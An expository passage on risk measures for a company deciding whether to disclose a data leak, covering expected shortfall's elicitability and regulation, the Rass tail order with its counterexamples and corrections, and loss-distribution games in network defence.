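Here *P* contains the manager's own probabilities for the states *s*. The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent under the exponential disutility curve $e^{aL}$. With *a* = 0.1, the entropic measure therefore gives the same figures as that curve did earlier, such as 11.77 million for Secret.

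In the first description, the manager trusts her probabilities and dislikes large losses more than proportionally. In the second, she cares only about average losses but allows for her probabilities being wrong. For Secret, the maximising distribution puts the chance of a leak at 67%, which gives an expected loss of 27.2 million, and the penalty for departing so far from 4% is 15.5 million. The difference is 11.77 million, the same figure as under the first description, so we cannot tell from her choices which description is true.

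The entropic measure is convex but not coherent, because doubling Secret's losses would more than double its capital, from 11.8 million to 47.9 million. Other certainty equivalents do not satisfy translation invariance. With the quadratic curve $(x/50)^2$, adding a sure loss of 10 million to Secret raises its certainty equivalent by only 6.6 million. The mean and the entropic measures are the only certainty equivalents that satisfy both monotonicity and translation invariance, a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to Bruno de Finetti in 1931.

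Expected utility can also set capital less directly. The firm chooses a loss function and a limit, then holds the smallest amount *m* that keeps the expected value of the function, applied to *L* − *m*, within the limit. Föllmer and Weber call such measures utility-based shortfall risk when the loss function is convex. An exponential loss function gives the entropic measure again. A function that is 1 when the loss exceeds the capital and 0 otherwise is not convex, but with a limit of 5% it gives the 95% VaR.

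### Can anyone check a forecast of expected shortfall?

A bank that estimates its VaR or ES every day needs to know whether its estimates are accurate. It can check VaR simply by counting the days when losses exceed it, which for the 99% VaR should be about two or three out of 250 trading days. ES is harder to check because it depends on how large the losses are on those few days.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting identified a deeper difficulty with ES by proving that it is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some penalty, calculated from the forecast and the actual outcome, has its lowest expected value when the forecast is the true value of that quantity. Without such a penalty, we cannot reliably compare two forecasters by their average penalties. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the expected squared error, and VaR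 is elicitable with a penalty that weights losses above the forecast more heavily than losses below it.

For example, Secret and a certain loss of 32.2 million have the same ES at the 95% level. If a suitable penalty existed, 32.2 million would be the best forecast for both. It would also be the best forecast for a coin toss between them, because the expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of their expected penalties. But the coin toss gives a loss of 40 million (2%), 32.2 million (50%) or 1 million (48%), and its ES is 35.3 million, so no suitable penalty exists.

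*On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves that the ES of a mixture is never lower than the corresponding average of the ES of its components, which helps explain why the coin toss has the higher figure. A firm with an ES limit of 33 million could therefore accept Secret or the certain loss, but not a coin toss between them.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) spells out what is lost: nobody can tell which of several competing ES forecasts is best by comparing their errors, whichever penalty they use. However, Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. The variance behaves similarly, since it is not elicitable alone but is elicitable together with the mean. Rewritten for losses, a simple penalty of the kind they describe is

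$$S(t, s, L) = e^{-s}\left(t + \frac{\max(L-t,\,0)}{1-\alpha} - s - 1\right)$$

for a forecaster who reports a VaR of *t* and an ES of *s*. The first two terms in the brackets are the reserve and the penalty from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Whatever *s* is, their average is lowest when *t* is the true VaR, and it then equals the true ES. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero shows that the best *s* is that same number.

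*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that only joint forecasts of VaR and ES can be compared, so a bank's ES estimate cannot be judged separately from its VaR estimate. In *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), Emmer, Kratz and Tasche suggest estimating the VaR first, then treating it as fixed and estimating the average loss beyond it, which is an ordinary mean.

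In *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) argue that elicitability is irrelevant for checking whether one model is correct but crucial for deciding which of two models is better. They simulated 250 days of returns 10,000 times. The average return changed daily, and one model used each day's average while the other used only the long-run distribution. When the bank had the better model, traditional and comparative tests gave similar results, fully approving it in 87 to 94% of runs. When the bank had the cruder model, the traditional tests still accepted it because its forecasts were right on average, but the comparative tests could detect that the regulator's standard model was better.

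They also suggest reversing the burden of proof. At present a regulator has to show that a bank's model is wrong. Under their proposal, the regulator could require the bank to show that its model is better than the standard one, much as a drug company has to show that a new medicine works.

Other researchers have found ways to test ES without comparing models. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests VaR forecasts at several levels together, which indirectly tests ES because an average of several VaRs approximates ES. It also reports that Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely defined a property called "backtestability", which ES has. ES's lack of elicitability is therefore a good reason to test it together with VaR, but only a weak one for going back to VaR alone.

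Expectiles are the only coherent measures that are elicitable by themselves. An expectile is the amount of capital at which the average excess of the loss over the capital, multiplied by a chosen factor, equals the average unused capital. With a factor of 10, the company would need 8.1 million for Publish, 10.5 million for Partial and 12.5 million for Secret. More generally, Föllmer and Weber report that an elicitable convex measure must be a utility-based shortfall risk, provided the penalty is reasonably well behaved. The convex measures whose forecasts can be ranked by themselves are therefore those derived from expected utility.

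Estimates can also be sensitive to small errors in the data. VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense because a few extreme observations hardly affect a quantile, but ES and other convex measures are not, since they are meant to respond to extreme losses. Föllmer and Weber describe an index of robustness for convex measures, from 0 to 1. ES and expectiles score 1, the square-root distortion scores 1/2, and the entropic measure scores 0 because the exponential gives the largest losses so much influence.

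These statistical arguments matter less to a company facing a single incident, because it has no daily record to test against. Its ES depends on the manager's judgement. If she thinks the chance of a leak is 2% instead of 4%, Secret's ES at the 95% level falls from 32.2 million to 16.6 million.

### Axioms for expected shortfall

Many measures are coherent, so coherence alone gives no reason to choose ES. *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (Wang and Zitikis, 2020) derives ES from four axioms. The first is monotonicity, and the second, law invariance, requires the capital to depend only on the loss distribution. The third, prudence, requires that the capital calculated from increasingly accurate approximations of a loss not be too low in the limit. VaR satisfies these three.

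The fourth axiom, no reward for concentration, requires that there be some stress event, such as a financial crisis, for which holding two losses together does not reduce capital if both are at their largest in that event. ES satisfies this because, for an event with a probability of 5%, the 95% ES of each loss is its average within the event, and the average of the combined loss is the sum of the two averages. Wang and Zitikis proved that adding this axiom to the other three leaves only ES, apart from a change of scale.

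Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, call the fourth axiom "arguably quite strong", because it requires capital to add up exactly. They replace it with a general aversion to concentration and find that the measure must then be a function of ES and the mean. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and a version of prudence leads back to ES alone. For a company choosing between actions, the combination of ES and the mean is more useful because it also accounts for ordinary losses. None of these axioms determines the level at which ES is calculated, which can affect which option is best for the company.

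### What regulators require

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR at the 99% level with ES at the 97.5% level as its standard measure of market risk. Wang and Zitikis quote its official reason, "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'". For normally distributed losses, the change barely raises the measure, from 2.33 to 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For losses like Partial's, it raises the measure from 12 million to 27.2 million.

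The new standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), was still not fully in force in the European Union in late 2026. According to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026), the rules were due to apply in full from January 2027. In June the European Commission announced a temporary regime until the end of 2029, which EU governments or the European Parliament could veto within six months. The Commission wanted to see first how the United States and Britain would apply the standard. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also intends to change the rules permanently.

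Even where the standard applies, many banks will not use ES to calculate their capital. ES is for banks that use their own models, but a bank can instead choose a standardised approach with formulas set by the regulator. Wood (2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, chose the standardised approach. Bautzer (2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*) found that the temporary relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. Risk managers expect further reforms to increase the use of such models only slightly, on a limited number of trading desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

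Insurers in the European Union still use VaR. Under the Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its losses over one year with a probability of 99.5%, or in all but the worst year in 200. The Swiss Solvency Test uses ES instead. At the 99.5% level, the VaR is 10 million for Publish, 40 million for Secret and 50 million for Partial, which is the worst outcome of each option. But VaR at this level would still leave out a disaster with a probability of 0.4%, whatever its size.

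### A limit on risk instead of a ranking

Regulators let a bank choose its investments but require it to hold enough capital for them. The bank then looks for the best return. The company could do the same by choosing the option with the lowest mean loss among those whose capital requirement is within its 30 million.

If the limit applies to ES at the 95% or 97.5% level, it rules out Secret, and the company chooses Partial, the cheaper of the other two options. At the 99% level, the limit also rules out Partial, so the company publishes. If the limit applies to VaR at the 95% level, all three options meet it, and the company keeps the incident secret.

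The limit is simple to explain to a board, but it makes the decision depend on small differences in the estimates. If the manager put the chance of a leak at 3.7% instead of 4%, Secret's ES at the 95% level would be 29.9 million. Secret would then satisfy the limit, and the company would choose it because it has the lowest mean loss.

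## The tail order, which compares distributions from the worst loss down

The ranking that Rass and colleagues propose puts the option with the smaller worst loss first and uses the rest of the distribution only to break ties. Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth (2021) call it the tail order in *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences*. Unlike expected shortfall, it does not require a manager to choose a level, a choice that can change which option ranks best.

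### The definition by moments

Rass and colleagues require each loss to have an upper limit, to be at least 1, and either to take separate values or to have a continuous density. The upper limit keeps every moment finite. The lower limit matters because powers of negative numbers change sign. Measured in millions, a sure profit of 1 million is a loss of −1. Its moments are −1, 1, −1, 1, …, which are alternately below and above the moments of a sure loss of zero. *Distribution-Valued Games* (Bürgin, 2020) gives these two losses as a pair that the tail order cannot rank. The company can avoid the problem by adding the same amount to every possible loss.

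Option A is at least as good as option B if its moments are eventually no larger, which means that for some number *K*

$$E(A^k) \le E(B^k) \quad \text{for every } k \ge K$$

The *k*-th moment is the expected disutility of a manager whose disutility from a loss $x$ is $x^k$, so its *k*-th root is her certainty equivalent. The table shows these certainty equivalents for the company's options, in millions of euros.

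| *k* | Publish | Partial | Secret | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 4.38 | 2.56 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
| 2 | 6.51 | 7.45 | 8.06 | Publish, Partial, Secret |
| 6 | 7.22 | 23.22 | 23.39 | Publish, Partial, Secret |
| 7 | 7.43 | 25.90 | 25.26 | Publish, Secret, Partial |
| 20 | 8.91 | 39.72 | 34.05 | Publish, Secret, Partial |
| 100 | 9.77 | 47.75 | 38.73 | Publish, Secret, Partial |

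The mean ranks Publish last, and moments 2 to 6 rank Secret last. From the seventh moment on, the order from best to worst is Publish, Secret, Partial, so this is the tail order. Partial's 1% chance of losing 50 million contributes $0.01 \times 50^k$ to its $k$th moment, and Secret's 4% chance of losing 40 million contributes $0.04 \times 40^k$. Partial's term is larger once $1.25^k$ exceeds 4, which first happens at $k = 7$. If Partial's chance of losing 50 million were one in a million, Partial would still rank last, but only from the 48th moment on.

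### Reading the order from a table of probabilities

If there are finitely many possible losses, a manager can compare two options without calculating moments. Rass and colleagues show that the manager can list the loss levels from the worst down and find the first level at which the options have different probabilities. The option with the lower probability at that level is better.

| Loss (€ million) | Publish | Partial | Secret |
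|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 12 | 0 | 19% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 96% |

Partial ranks last because of the first row, and Secret ranks behind Publish because of the second. The other five rows don't affect the ranking. The sizes of the losses matter only in determining which is larger. If a leak cost 49,999,999 euros, Partial would still rank last. At 50 million euros, Secret would rank last instead, because its chance of the worst loss would rise from 1% to 4%.

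Bürgin describes these preferences as maximally risk-averse. For example, consider a gamble that loses 1 million euros, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 50 million. Its mean loss is about 1 million euros and five cents, but the tail order ranks a sure loss of 10 million as better. The gamble's moments are larger than those of the sure loss from the 13th on. If the chance of losing 50 million were much smaller, the gamble's moments would still become larger, but starting from a higher one.

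A manager who follows this order would therefore pay any premium below 39 million to insure against the extra loss from a leak, whether the chance of a leak was 4% or one in a billion. She also has no certainty equivalent for an uncertain loss. She prefers every sure loss below 40 million to Secret, but prefers Secret to a sure loss of 40 million, so no sure loss is exactly as bad as Secret.

### The axiom it violates

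With finitely many loss levels, the tail order satisfies three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. It can compare any two options, and its comparisons are transitive. Independence also holds, because mixing two options with the same third lottery shrinks every difference between their probabilities by the same factor, so the first difference keeps its sign. For example, the manager would rank the company's options in the same order after learning of a separate problem with a 50% chance of bringing the total loss to 50 million. The square-root distortion reversed the order of Publish and Secret in that case.

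The tail order violates both requirements of the continuity axiom. A sure loss of 1 million is better than a sure loss of 10 million, which is better than a sure loss of 50 million, but no mixture of the first and third is better than the second. The opposite failure, in which every mixture is better than the middle option, requires options that share a worst loss. Let A be a sure loss of 1 million. Let B and C each have a 10% chance of costing 50 million; otherwise, B costs 1 million and C costs 10 million. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Mixing any amount of A into C lowers the chance of losing 50 million below 10%, so every such mixture is better than B.

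In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that a person who satisfies all the axioms of expected utility except continuity still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but each outcome may need a list of utilities instead of one, with the later ones used only to break ties. The tail order has this form. For the company, the first disutility is 1 for a loss of 50 million and 0 for every other loss, the second is 1 for a loss of 40 million and 0 otherwise, and so on down the table. Each expected disutility is then the probability of that loss in the table.

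For any short list of options, an ordinary disutility curve gives the same ranking as the tail order. For the company's three options, the curve $x^7$ is enough. A manager with that curve considers a 50% chance of losing 10 million as bad as a sure loss of 9.1 million, which is very cautious but still fits all four axioms. The tail order goes beyond expected utility only because no single power works for every possible list. The tail order, which Rass and colleagues proposed as a replacement for expected utility, is therefore a limiting case of it.

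### What the hyperreal numbers add

Rass and colleagues derive the tail order by turning each distribution into a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal is built from an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers. For example, 5 corresponds to the sequence 5, 5, 5 and so on. One hyperreal is smaller than another if its sequence is lower in "most" positions.

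A free ultrafilter determines which sets of positions in a sequence count as most of them. No finite set counts, and exactly one of any set and its complement does. If two sets count, so does their overlap, and any set that contains a set that counts also counts. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is larger than every ordinary number because it exceeds any given number in all but finitely many positions. But the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0 if the odd positions count and 1 if the even ones do, which depends on the ultrafilter. Rass notes that mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot construct one.

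The hyperreal for a loss distribution is defined by its sequence of moments. If one option's moments are eventually smaller than another's, every free ultrafilter ranks the two options the same way, because there are only finitely many exceptions. A sure loss of *a* must correspond to the sequence *a*, *a*², *a*³, …. If it corresponded to *a*, *a*, *a*, … instead, a sure loss of any size would rank ahead of every uncertain one.

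The moments of a mixture are averages of the moments of its components, so the ranking is again a form of expected disutility, with the hyperreal $(x, x^2, x^3, \dots)$ as the disutility of losing *x*. A loss of 50 million is then infinitely many times as bad as a loss of 40 million, because $1.25^k$ grows without limit. Rass wanted to use hyperreals as payoffs in games because they can be added, multiplied and compared like ordinary numbers.

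### Do the published examples need the new rule?

Rass and colleagues illustrate the tail order with three pairs of standard distributions and three sets of data. The table leaves out the data set of expert ratings. For each of the other five examples, it lists a simpler rule that gives the same ranking as the tail order.

| Comparison | Better by the tail order | Simpler rule with the same verdict |
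|---|---|---|
| Two Gumbel distributions with means 30 and 31, both with variance 5 | Mean 30 | Lower mean |
| Two Gumbel distributions with variances 7 and 8, both with mean 5 | Variance 7 | Lower variance |
| Gamma and Weibull distributions with the same mean and variance | Weibull | Lower 95% VaR (10.56 against 10.75) |
| Nile, 1871–1920 and 1921–1970 | 1921–1970 | Lower mean or lower maximum |
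| Simulated malware outbreaks | Configuration 2 | Second-order dominance |

Rass and colleagues use the Nile data, which record the river's annual flow, to ask which half-century was more prone to flooding. They smooth the 50 observations from each period into a density and compare the upper ends of the two densities, which are about 1,449 for the earlier period and 1,215 for the later one. Comparing the highest observations, 1,370 and 1,170, gives the same ranking without smoothing. The average flow also fell, from 984 to 854.

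The gamma and Weibull pair is the best example of why to look beyond mean and variance. Second-order dominance cannot rank the two, because when means are equal it requires the better distribution to have a smaller variance. But managers already had measures of tail risk, such as VaR.

The Gumbel distributions in the examples extend below zero without limit, which Rass and colleagues' own conditions exclude. The first five moments, which they print for each distribution, are in a consistent order in both pairs, but that order fails at higher moments. For the pair with mean 5, the ninth moment is about 29.3 million for the distribution with variance 8 and 31.3 million for the one with variance 7, which reverses the order. From then on, the distribution with variance 8 has the larger even moments and the smaller odd ones, so the definition ranks neither above the other. The same happens with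 the first pair, but only at much higher moments. The intended rankings hold if the analyst first cuts off the negative losses and sets a high enough upper limit.

### Losses without an upper limit

Rass and colleagues also set an upper limit on losses to extend the tail order to heavy-tailed distributions. They rank one distribution above another if it is better under every sufficiently high limit, with the same limit applied to both. This happens, for example, if the first density is less than some fixed fraction of the second at all large losses.

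In the Pareto version of the company's choice, 40 and 50 million were the minimum losses in the worst outcomes. If the total loss is capped at any level above 50 million, Secret is 3.2 times as likely as Partial to reach the cap, so the tail order ranks Publish first, Partial second and Secret last. For these losses the tail order does better than the mean because its ranking is the same under every such cap, while the mean ranked a different option first under each of three caps.

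But the limit has to be the same for both. If Partial's losses could reach 2 billion and Secret's only 1 billion, Partial would rank last. Rass and colleagues prove that an analyst who may choose the limits separately can always produce either order. Even with a common limit, the ranking may depend on which limit is chosen. In one of their examples, one loss takes only even values and the other only odd values, and the ranking switches each time the limit rises by one.

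For normal distributions, the extended rule compares standard deviations first and considers the means only if those are equal. A loss with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.01 has a heavier tail, at sufficiently extreme values, than a loss with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 1, so the rule ranks it as worse, which few managers would accept.

The company's ranking also depends on where the limit is applied. Suppose its other results vary independently of the incident, with a Laplace distribution and a standard deviation of 25 million, as in the earlier discussion of background risk. If the manager caps the total loss at 100 million, the chance of reaching the cap is 0.245% with Secret and just over 0.251% with either of the others. Partial is very slightly ahead of Publish, so the order is Secret, Partial, Publish. Publish, which ranked first for the incident alone, is now last. If she instead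 caps the other losses before adding the incident, the worst totals differ only by the worst losses from the incident, and Publish ranks first again.

### Densities whose moments never settle

Rass and colleagues originally claimed that the tail order can compare any two distributions that meet their conditions. The proof, which first appeared in Rass's 2015 paper, assumes that when two densities differ, one must stay above the other just before the last point where they differ. In his bachelor's thesis, Bürgin found that this assumption is wrong, because two continuous curves can cross infinitely often as they approach a point. The thesis includes two distributions, constructed by Jeremias Epperlein, that alternate forever in which has the larger moment as the moment's order increases. It leaves open whether this can happen when both densities are continuous.

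Bürgin and colleagues then proved that it can, even for perfectly smooth densities. They divide the range of losses into infinitely many strips that get narrower towards the maximum. They use the lowest strip to make the probabilities add up to 1. Above it, the density *f* is higher in every odd strip and *g* in every even one, and the lower density is always two-thirds of the higher.

They then fix the heights one strip at a time. A high enough moment depends almost entirely on the strip with the largest losses considered so far, so they choose a moment at which the first strip outweighs all smaller losses. At that moment *f* has the larger value, and they keep the heights of all later strips too small to change this. Next they choose a still higher moment at which the second strip outweighs all smaller losses, and there *g* has the larger value. Repeating these steps gives an endless series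 of moments at which the lead alternates. The lead between the company's options Secret and Partial also alternates, changing twice, but with finitely many loss levels it can change only finitely often.

Requiring each density to have a single peak does not exclude such cases. Bürgin and colleagues show this by adding a small amount of the alternating pattern to the downward slope of a smooth, single-peaked density. If the amount is small enough, the density still falls all along that slope, so neither density has a second peak, but their moments still alternate.

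Hyperreal numbers do not solve the problem. Bürgin and colleagues adjust the construction so that one ultrafilter ranks *f* below *g* and another ranks *g* below *f*, which makes the ranking depend on a choice unrelated to the losses. They also construct two different smooth densities that share infinitely many moments and therefore correspond to the same hyperreal number under some ultrafilters. The numbers of the shared moments must be sparse, as the powers of 2 are. By a theorem of Müntz and Szász, two different distributions of bounded positive losses cannot share the moments numbered $n_1, n_2, \dots$ if the sum of the reciprocals $1/n_j$ is infinite, as it is for the even numbers.

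Rass and colleagues interpreted the tail order to mean that extreme losses above some threshold are less likely under the better option. Bürgin and colleagues give a counterexample in which every moment of one distribution is smaller than the corresponding moment of the other, yet the two exceedance curves cross infinitely often near the maximum. They also describe two options, one better than a third and one worse, where a coin toss between the two cannot be compared with the third. So in general the tail order violates completeness as well as continuity.

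The counterexamples are unlikely to arise by accident. Bürgin and colleagues prove that the tail order can compare any two bounded distributions whose densities consist of finitely many polynomial or other analytic pieces. This includes most textbook distributions once the analyst sets an upper limit on the loss. The tail order can also compare histograms and lists of scenarios, because they have finitely many levels.

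### The repair and the correction

The two groups then collaborated on a repair. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2022) restricts the rule to densities made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Two different polynomials can cross only finitely often, so just below the maximum loss either one density is higher or the two are identical. The order is therefore complete for this class and does not depend on the ultrafilter.

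They also give a procedure for comparing two such densities. The analyst first compares their heights at the maximum loss, where the lower density is better. If the heights are equal, she compares the slopes there, then the second derivatives and so on, to find which density is lower just before the maximum. If the densities are identical on the whole last piece, she moves down to the next piece. This is the same procedure as for the table of probabilities, with derivatives in place of loss levels.

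In September 2025, *Correction* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2025) added a condition to three of the 2016 article's theorems, including the one about comparing any two distributions. The densities must now differ at the right endpoint of their common range. Because the densities are continuous, one then stays above the other for some distance below the endpoint, as the original proof had assumed.

The condition excludes the counterexamples, in which both densities fall to zero at the maximum loss. But it also excludes many ordinary pairs whose densities both fall to zero there, including some that the tail order can rank. The corrected theorems therefore no longer show that the order can rank every pair in the class for which the 2016 article defined it.

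### Can a close approximation reverse the order?

The 2022 repair relies on approximation, because few loss distributions have densities that are exactly piecewise polynomial. Rass and his coauthors prove that a piecewise polynomial density can approximate any continuous density on a bounded range, with the largest vertical gap between the two as small as the analyst likes. But they acknowledge that many approximations are equally close and that the order can depend on which one she picks.

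Whether approximating the densities can reverse the order depends on their heights at the maximum loss. If the original densities differ there, approximations that each stay within less than half the difference cannot reverse the order. If the heights are equal, a tiny error in either direction decides the comparison, however close the approximations are. A sufficiently close approximation is therefore safe exactly when the condition in the 2025 correction holds.

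Even then, the required accuracy may be hard to achieve, because densities are usually very low near the maximum loss. In a trial on artificial data, Rass and colleagues aimed for an error of at most 0.1 and needed a polynomial of order 2,456. If both densities are below 0.1 at the maximum, an approximation with that much error could rank the two distributions either way.

Approximations that change the maximum loss are even riskier. Suppose an analyst gives Publish a one-in-a-billion chance of costing 51 million instead of 6 million. Its mean loss rises by less than five cents, and its expected disutility under the quadratic curve $(x/50)^2$ is still 0.0170, but it falls from first place to last under the tail order.

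Smoothing data can have a similar effect. A common method replaces each observation with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. Far beyond the largest observation, the density with the wider bell curves is always higher, regardless of the data. The width depends on how scattered the observations are and how many there are, so an option can rank lower just because the analyst has less data about it. With Rass and colleagues' expert ratings, smoothing reversed the verdict they had reached from broad categories.

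The 2022 paper recommends either building the model from piecewise polynomials or sorting losses into categories and comparing their probabilities from the worst category down. Ali Alshawish, who worked with the Passau group, had proposed setting the category boundaries according to the decision maker's attitude to risk. If the company's top category is every loss above 30 million, the probability of a loss in that category is zero for Publish, 1% for Partial and 4% for Secret, and the extra one-in-a-billion chance no longer moves Publish from first place. The ranking still depends on the boundary, because Secret ranks last when it is set at 30 million and Partial ranks last when it is set at 45 million.

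## Games whose payoffs are loss distributions

In the comparisons so far, each action had a single loss distribution, whatever anyone else decided. That makes sense if the danger is a whistleblower whom the company cannot predict. Suppose instead that a hacker has the files and wants to do as much damage as possible. If the company keeps the incident secret, he leaks the files and it loses 40 million euros. If it tells only the affected customers, his leak costs it 50 million. If it publishes, he has nothing left to reveal, and it loses 6 or 10 million as before. Publishing immediately first-order dominates both alternatives, so even a manager who looked only at mean losses would choose it.

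Game theory deals with decisions like this, where the result depends on the choices of several players. The company's decision is easy because the hacker will leak if he can. Most security problems are harder because each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

### Defending a network against a hidden intruder

Rass, König and Schauer (2017), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, consider intruders who move through an organisation's network step by step while avoiding detection. Their example is a network of three computers with eight known routes to the most valuable one. The defender can patch software, switch off services, reinstall machines or train staff. None of these measures is reliable. For example, a patch may not exist yet, or may arrive after the intruder has created another way in, and staff gradually forget their training.

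Each pair of defence and attack leads to a loss distribution. Rass and colleagues suggest estimating it by asking experts to grade the likely damage and counting how many choose each grade. This preserves disagreements that an average would hide. But it treats the share of experts who choose "high" as the probability of a high loss, even though those experts may know something the others do not.

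The defender rarely knows what the intruder wants, so Rass and colleagues assume he wants to make her losses as large as possible. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning one player's loss is the other's gain. The assumption is cautious because a defence that limits the damage from such an intruder also limits the damage from one with other aims.

### Mixing strategies mixes the distributions

A small game by Bürgin and colleagues shows how the choice of ranking rule matters. We can restate it for the company, which has two servers but only one security team. Each night the team guards one server and the attacker chooses one to attack. The table uses the original game's probabilities, but we invented the servers and the amounts, which are in millions of euros.

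| Defence | Attack on server 1 | Attack on server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard server 1 | 1 (60%), 12 (30%), 40 (10%) | 1 (30%), 12 (20%), 40 (50%) |
| Guard server 2 | 1 (30%), 12 (20%), 40 (50%) | 1 (80%), 12 (10%), 40 (10%) |

If the team used a pure strategy, always guarding the same server, the attacker would choose the other. The manager can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing the action at random according to set probabilities.

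Suppose she chooses defence *i* with probability $p_i$ and the attacker independently chooses attack *j* with probability $q_j$. By the law of total probability, the chance of losing at most *x* is

$$P(L \le x) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, F_{ij}(x)$$

where $F_{ij}(x)$ is that chance when defence *i* meets attack *j*. If both players toss a fair coin, each cell of the table has a weight of one quarter, and the company loses 1 million (50%), 12 million (20%) or 40 million (30%).

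In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, if the payoffs are ordinary numbers and players care about their average payoff.

Expected utility meets this condition, because it turns each loss distribution into a number. With the manager's curve $(x/50)^2$, the expected disutility is 0.0815 if she guards server 1 and the attacker chooses it too, 0.0701 if both choose server 2, and 0.3316 if they choose different servers. If *p* is the probability that she guards server 1, both attacks are equally damaging when

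$$0.0815\,p + 0.3316\,(1-p) = 0.3316\,p + 0.0701\,(1-p)$$

The solution is 51.1%. The same calculation from the attacker's side shows that she should also choose server 1 with probability 51.1%. The result is as bad for her as a sure loss of 22.6 million, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. So using loss distributions as payoffs poses no special problem for game theory if the players use expected utility.

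### The same game under the tail order

Now suppose both players use the tail order, which compares distributions from the worst loss down. The manager first tries to minimise the chance of losing 40 million, and the attacker tries to maximise it. Any equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the simpler game in which only this chance matters. That game has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each server half the time and the chance of losing 40 million is 30%.

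While the manager plays this strategy, the chance of losing 40 million is 30% whichever server the attacker chooses, so the attacker compares the chances of losing 12 million. The chance is 25% if he always attacks server 1, 15% if he always attacks server 2, and 20% if he tosses a coin. He therefore prefers to always attack server 1. But then the manager should always guard server 1, which cuts the chance of losing 40 million to 10%, and the attacker should switch to server 2. The game therefore has no equilibrium, because the only possible one fails.

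In an ordinary zero-sum game, the best result the defender can guarantee equals the best the attacker can guarantee. Here the two guarantees match only for the chance of the worst loss, 40 million. The manager's coin toss ensures that the chance of losing 12 million is at most 25%, and the attacker's ensures that it is at least 15%. Neither can improve their limit without accepting a worse guarantee on the chance of losing 40 million.

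### Why Nash's proof does not apply

Nash's theorem can be proved with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires a form of continuity. A reply that is best against every strategy in a convergent sequence must also be a best reply to the limit. Bürgin shows that the tail order violates this requirement.

If the manager in the server game guards server 1 slightly more than half the time, even 50.0001% of the time, the attacker's only best reply is to attack server 2, because that gives him the higher chance of causing the 40 million loss. At exactly 50%, his only best reply is to attack server 1. But under expected utility, both attacks are best replies at the point where he switches, and so is every mixture of them.

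Disutility curves of the form $x^k$ give equilibria that approximate the one the tail order lacks. The manager guards server 1 with probability 53.5% when *k* is 1, 51.1% when it is 2, and 50.003% when it is 7. The probability approaches 50% as *k* grows but never reaches it. A manager who wants to be nearly as cautious as the tail order requires can therefore use a high *k* and still have an equilibrium.

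Rass and colleagues stated in 2017 that equilibria exist under the tail order, because results about ordinary numbers carry over to the hyperreals. In a 2022 paper with Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, they explained that an equilibrium exists among the hyperreals, but that its probabilities may be hyperreal too. In the server game, the manager would have to guard server 1 with a probability of 50% plus an infinitely small amount, which no coin or computer could produce.

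Players also cannot find such an equilibrium by trial and error. In fictitious play, a standard method, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's past play. Rass and colleagues note that the method converges if the software treats almost equal payoffs as identical, as early versions of their program did, but the result may not be a Nash equilibrium.

### How often do equilibria exist?

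The server game is not unusual. Bürgin proved that almost all tail-ordered two-player games with finitely many loss levels have an equilibrium only if they have one in pure strategies. In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes must give the same probability of each loss level. The opponent can usually choose probabilities that make those actions equally likely to cause the worst loss, but the same probabilities make them equally likely to cause the next-worst loss only by coincidence.

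If the payoffs of a zero-sum game are random, the chance that it has a pure equilibrium is

$$\frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n-1)!}$$

for *m* defences and *n* attacks. It is two thirds for a game with two of each, but only 2.4% for one with four defences and eight attacks, as many as in the network example. If the players' payoffs are unrelated instead of opposed, the chance approaches 63% as the game grows.

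"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. The proof assumes that every entry is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, but the probabilities in a real loss distribution must add up to one. Expert ratings also produce many exact ties, such as when several defences have no chance of the worst outcome. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to practical games. The company's game with the hacker has a pure equilibrium, in which the company publishes, and the tail order handles this game without difficulty.

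### Solving one loss level at a time

Rass and colleagues propose a lexicographic equilibrium to replace Nash's. The defender first finds the strategies that minimise the chance of the worst loss under whichever attack makes that loss most likely. Among these, she keeps those that do the same for the next-worst loss, and continues until only one strategy remains or she has considered every level of loss. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves easily, with one extra constraint that preserves the earlier steps' results.

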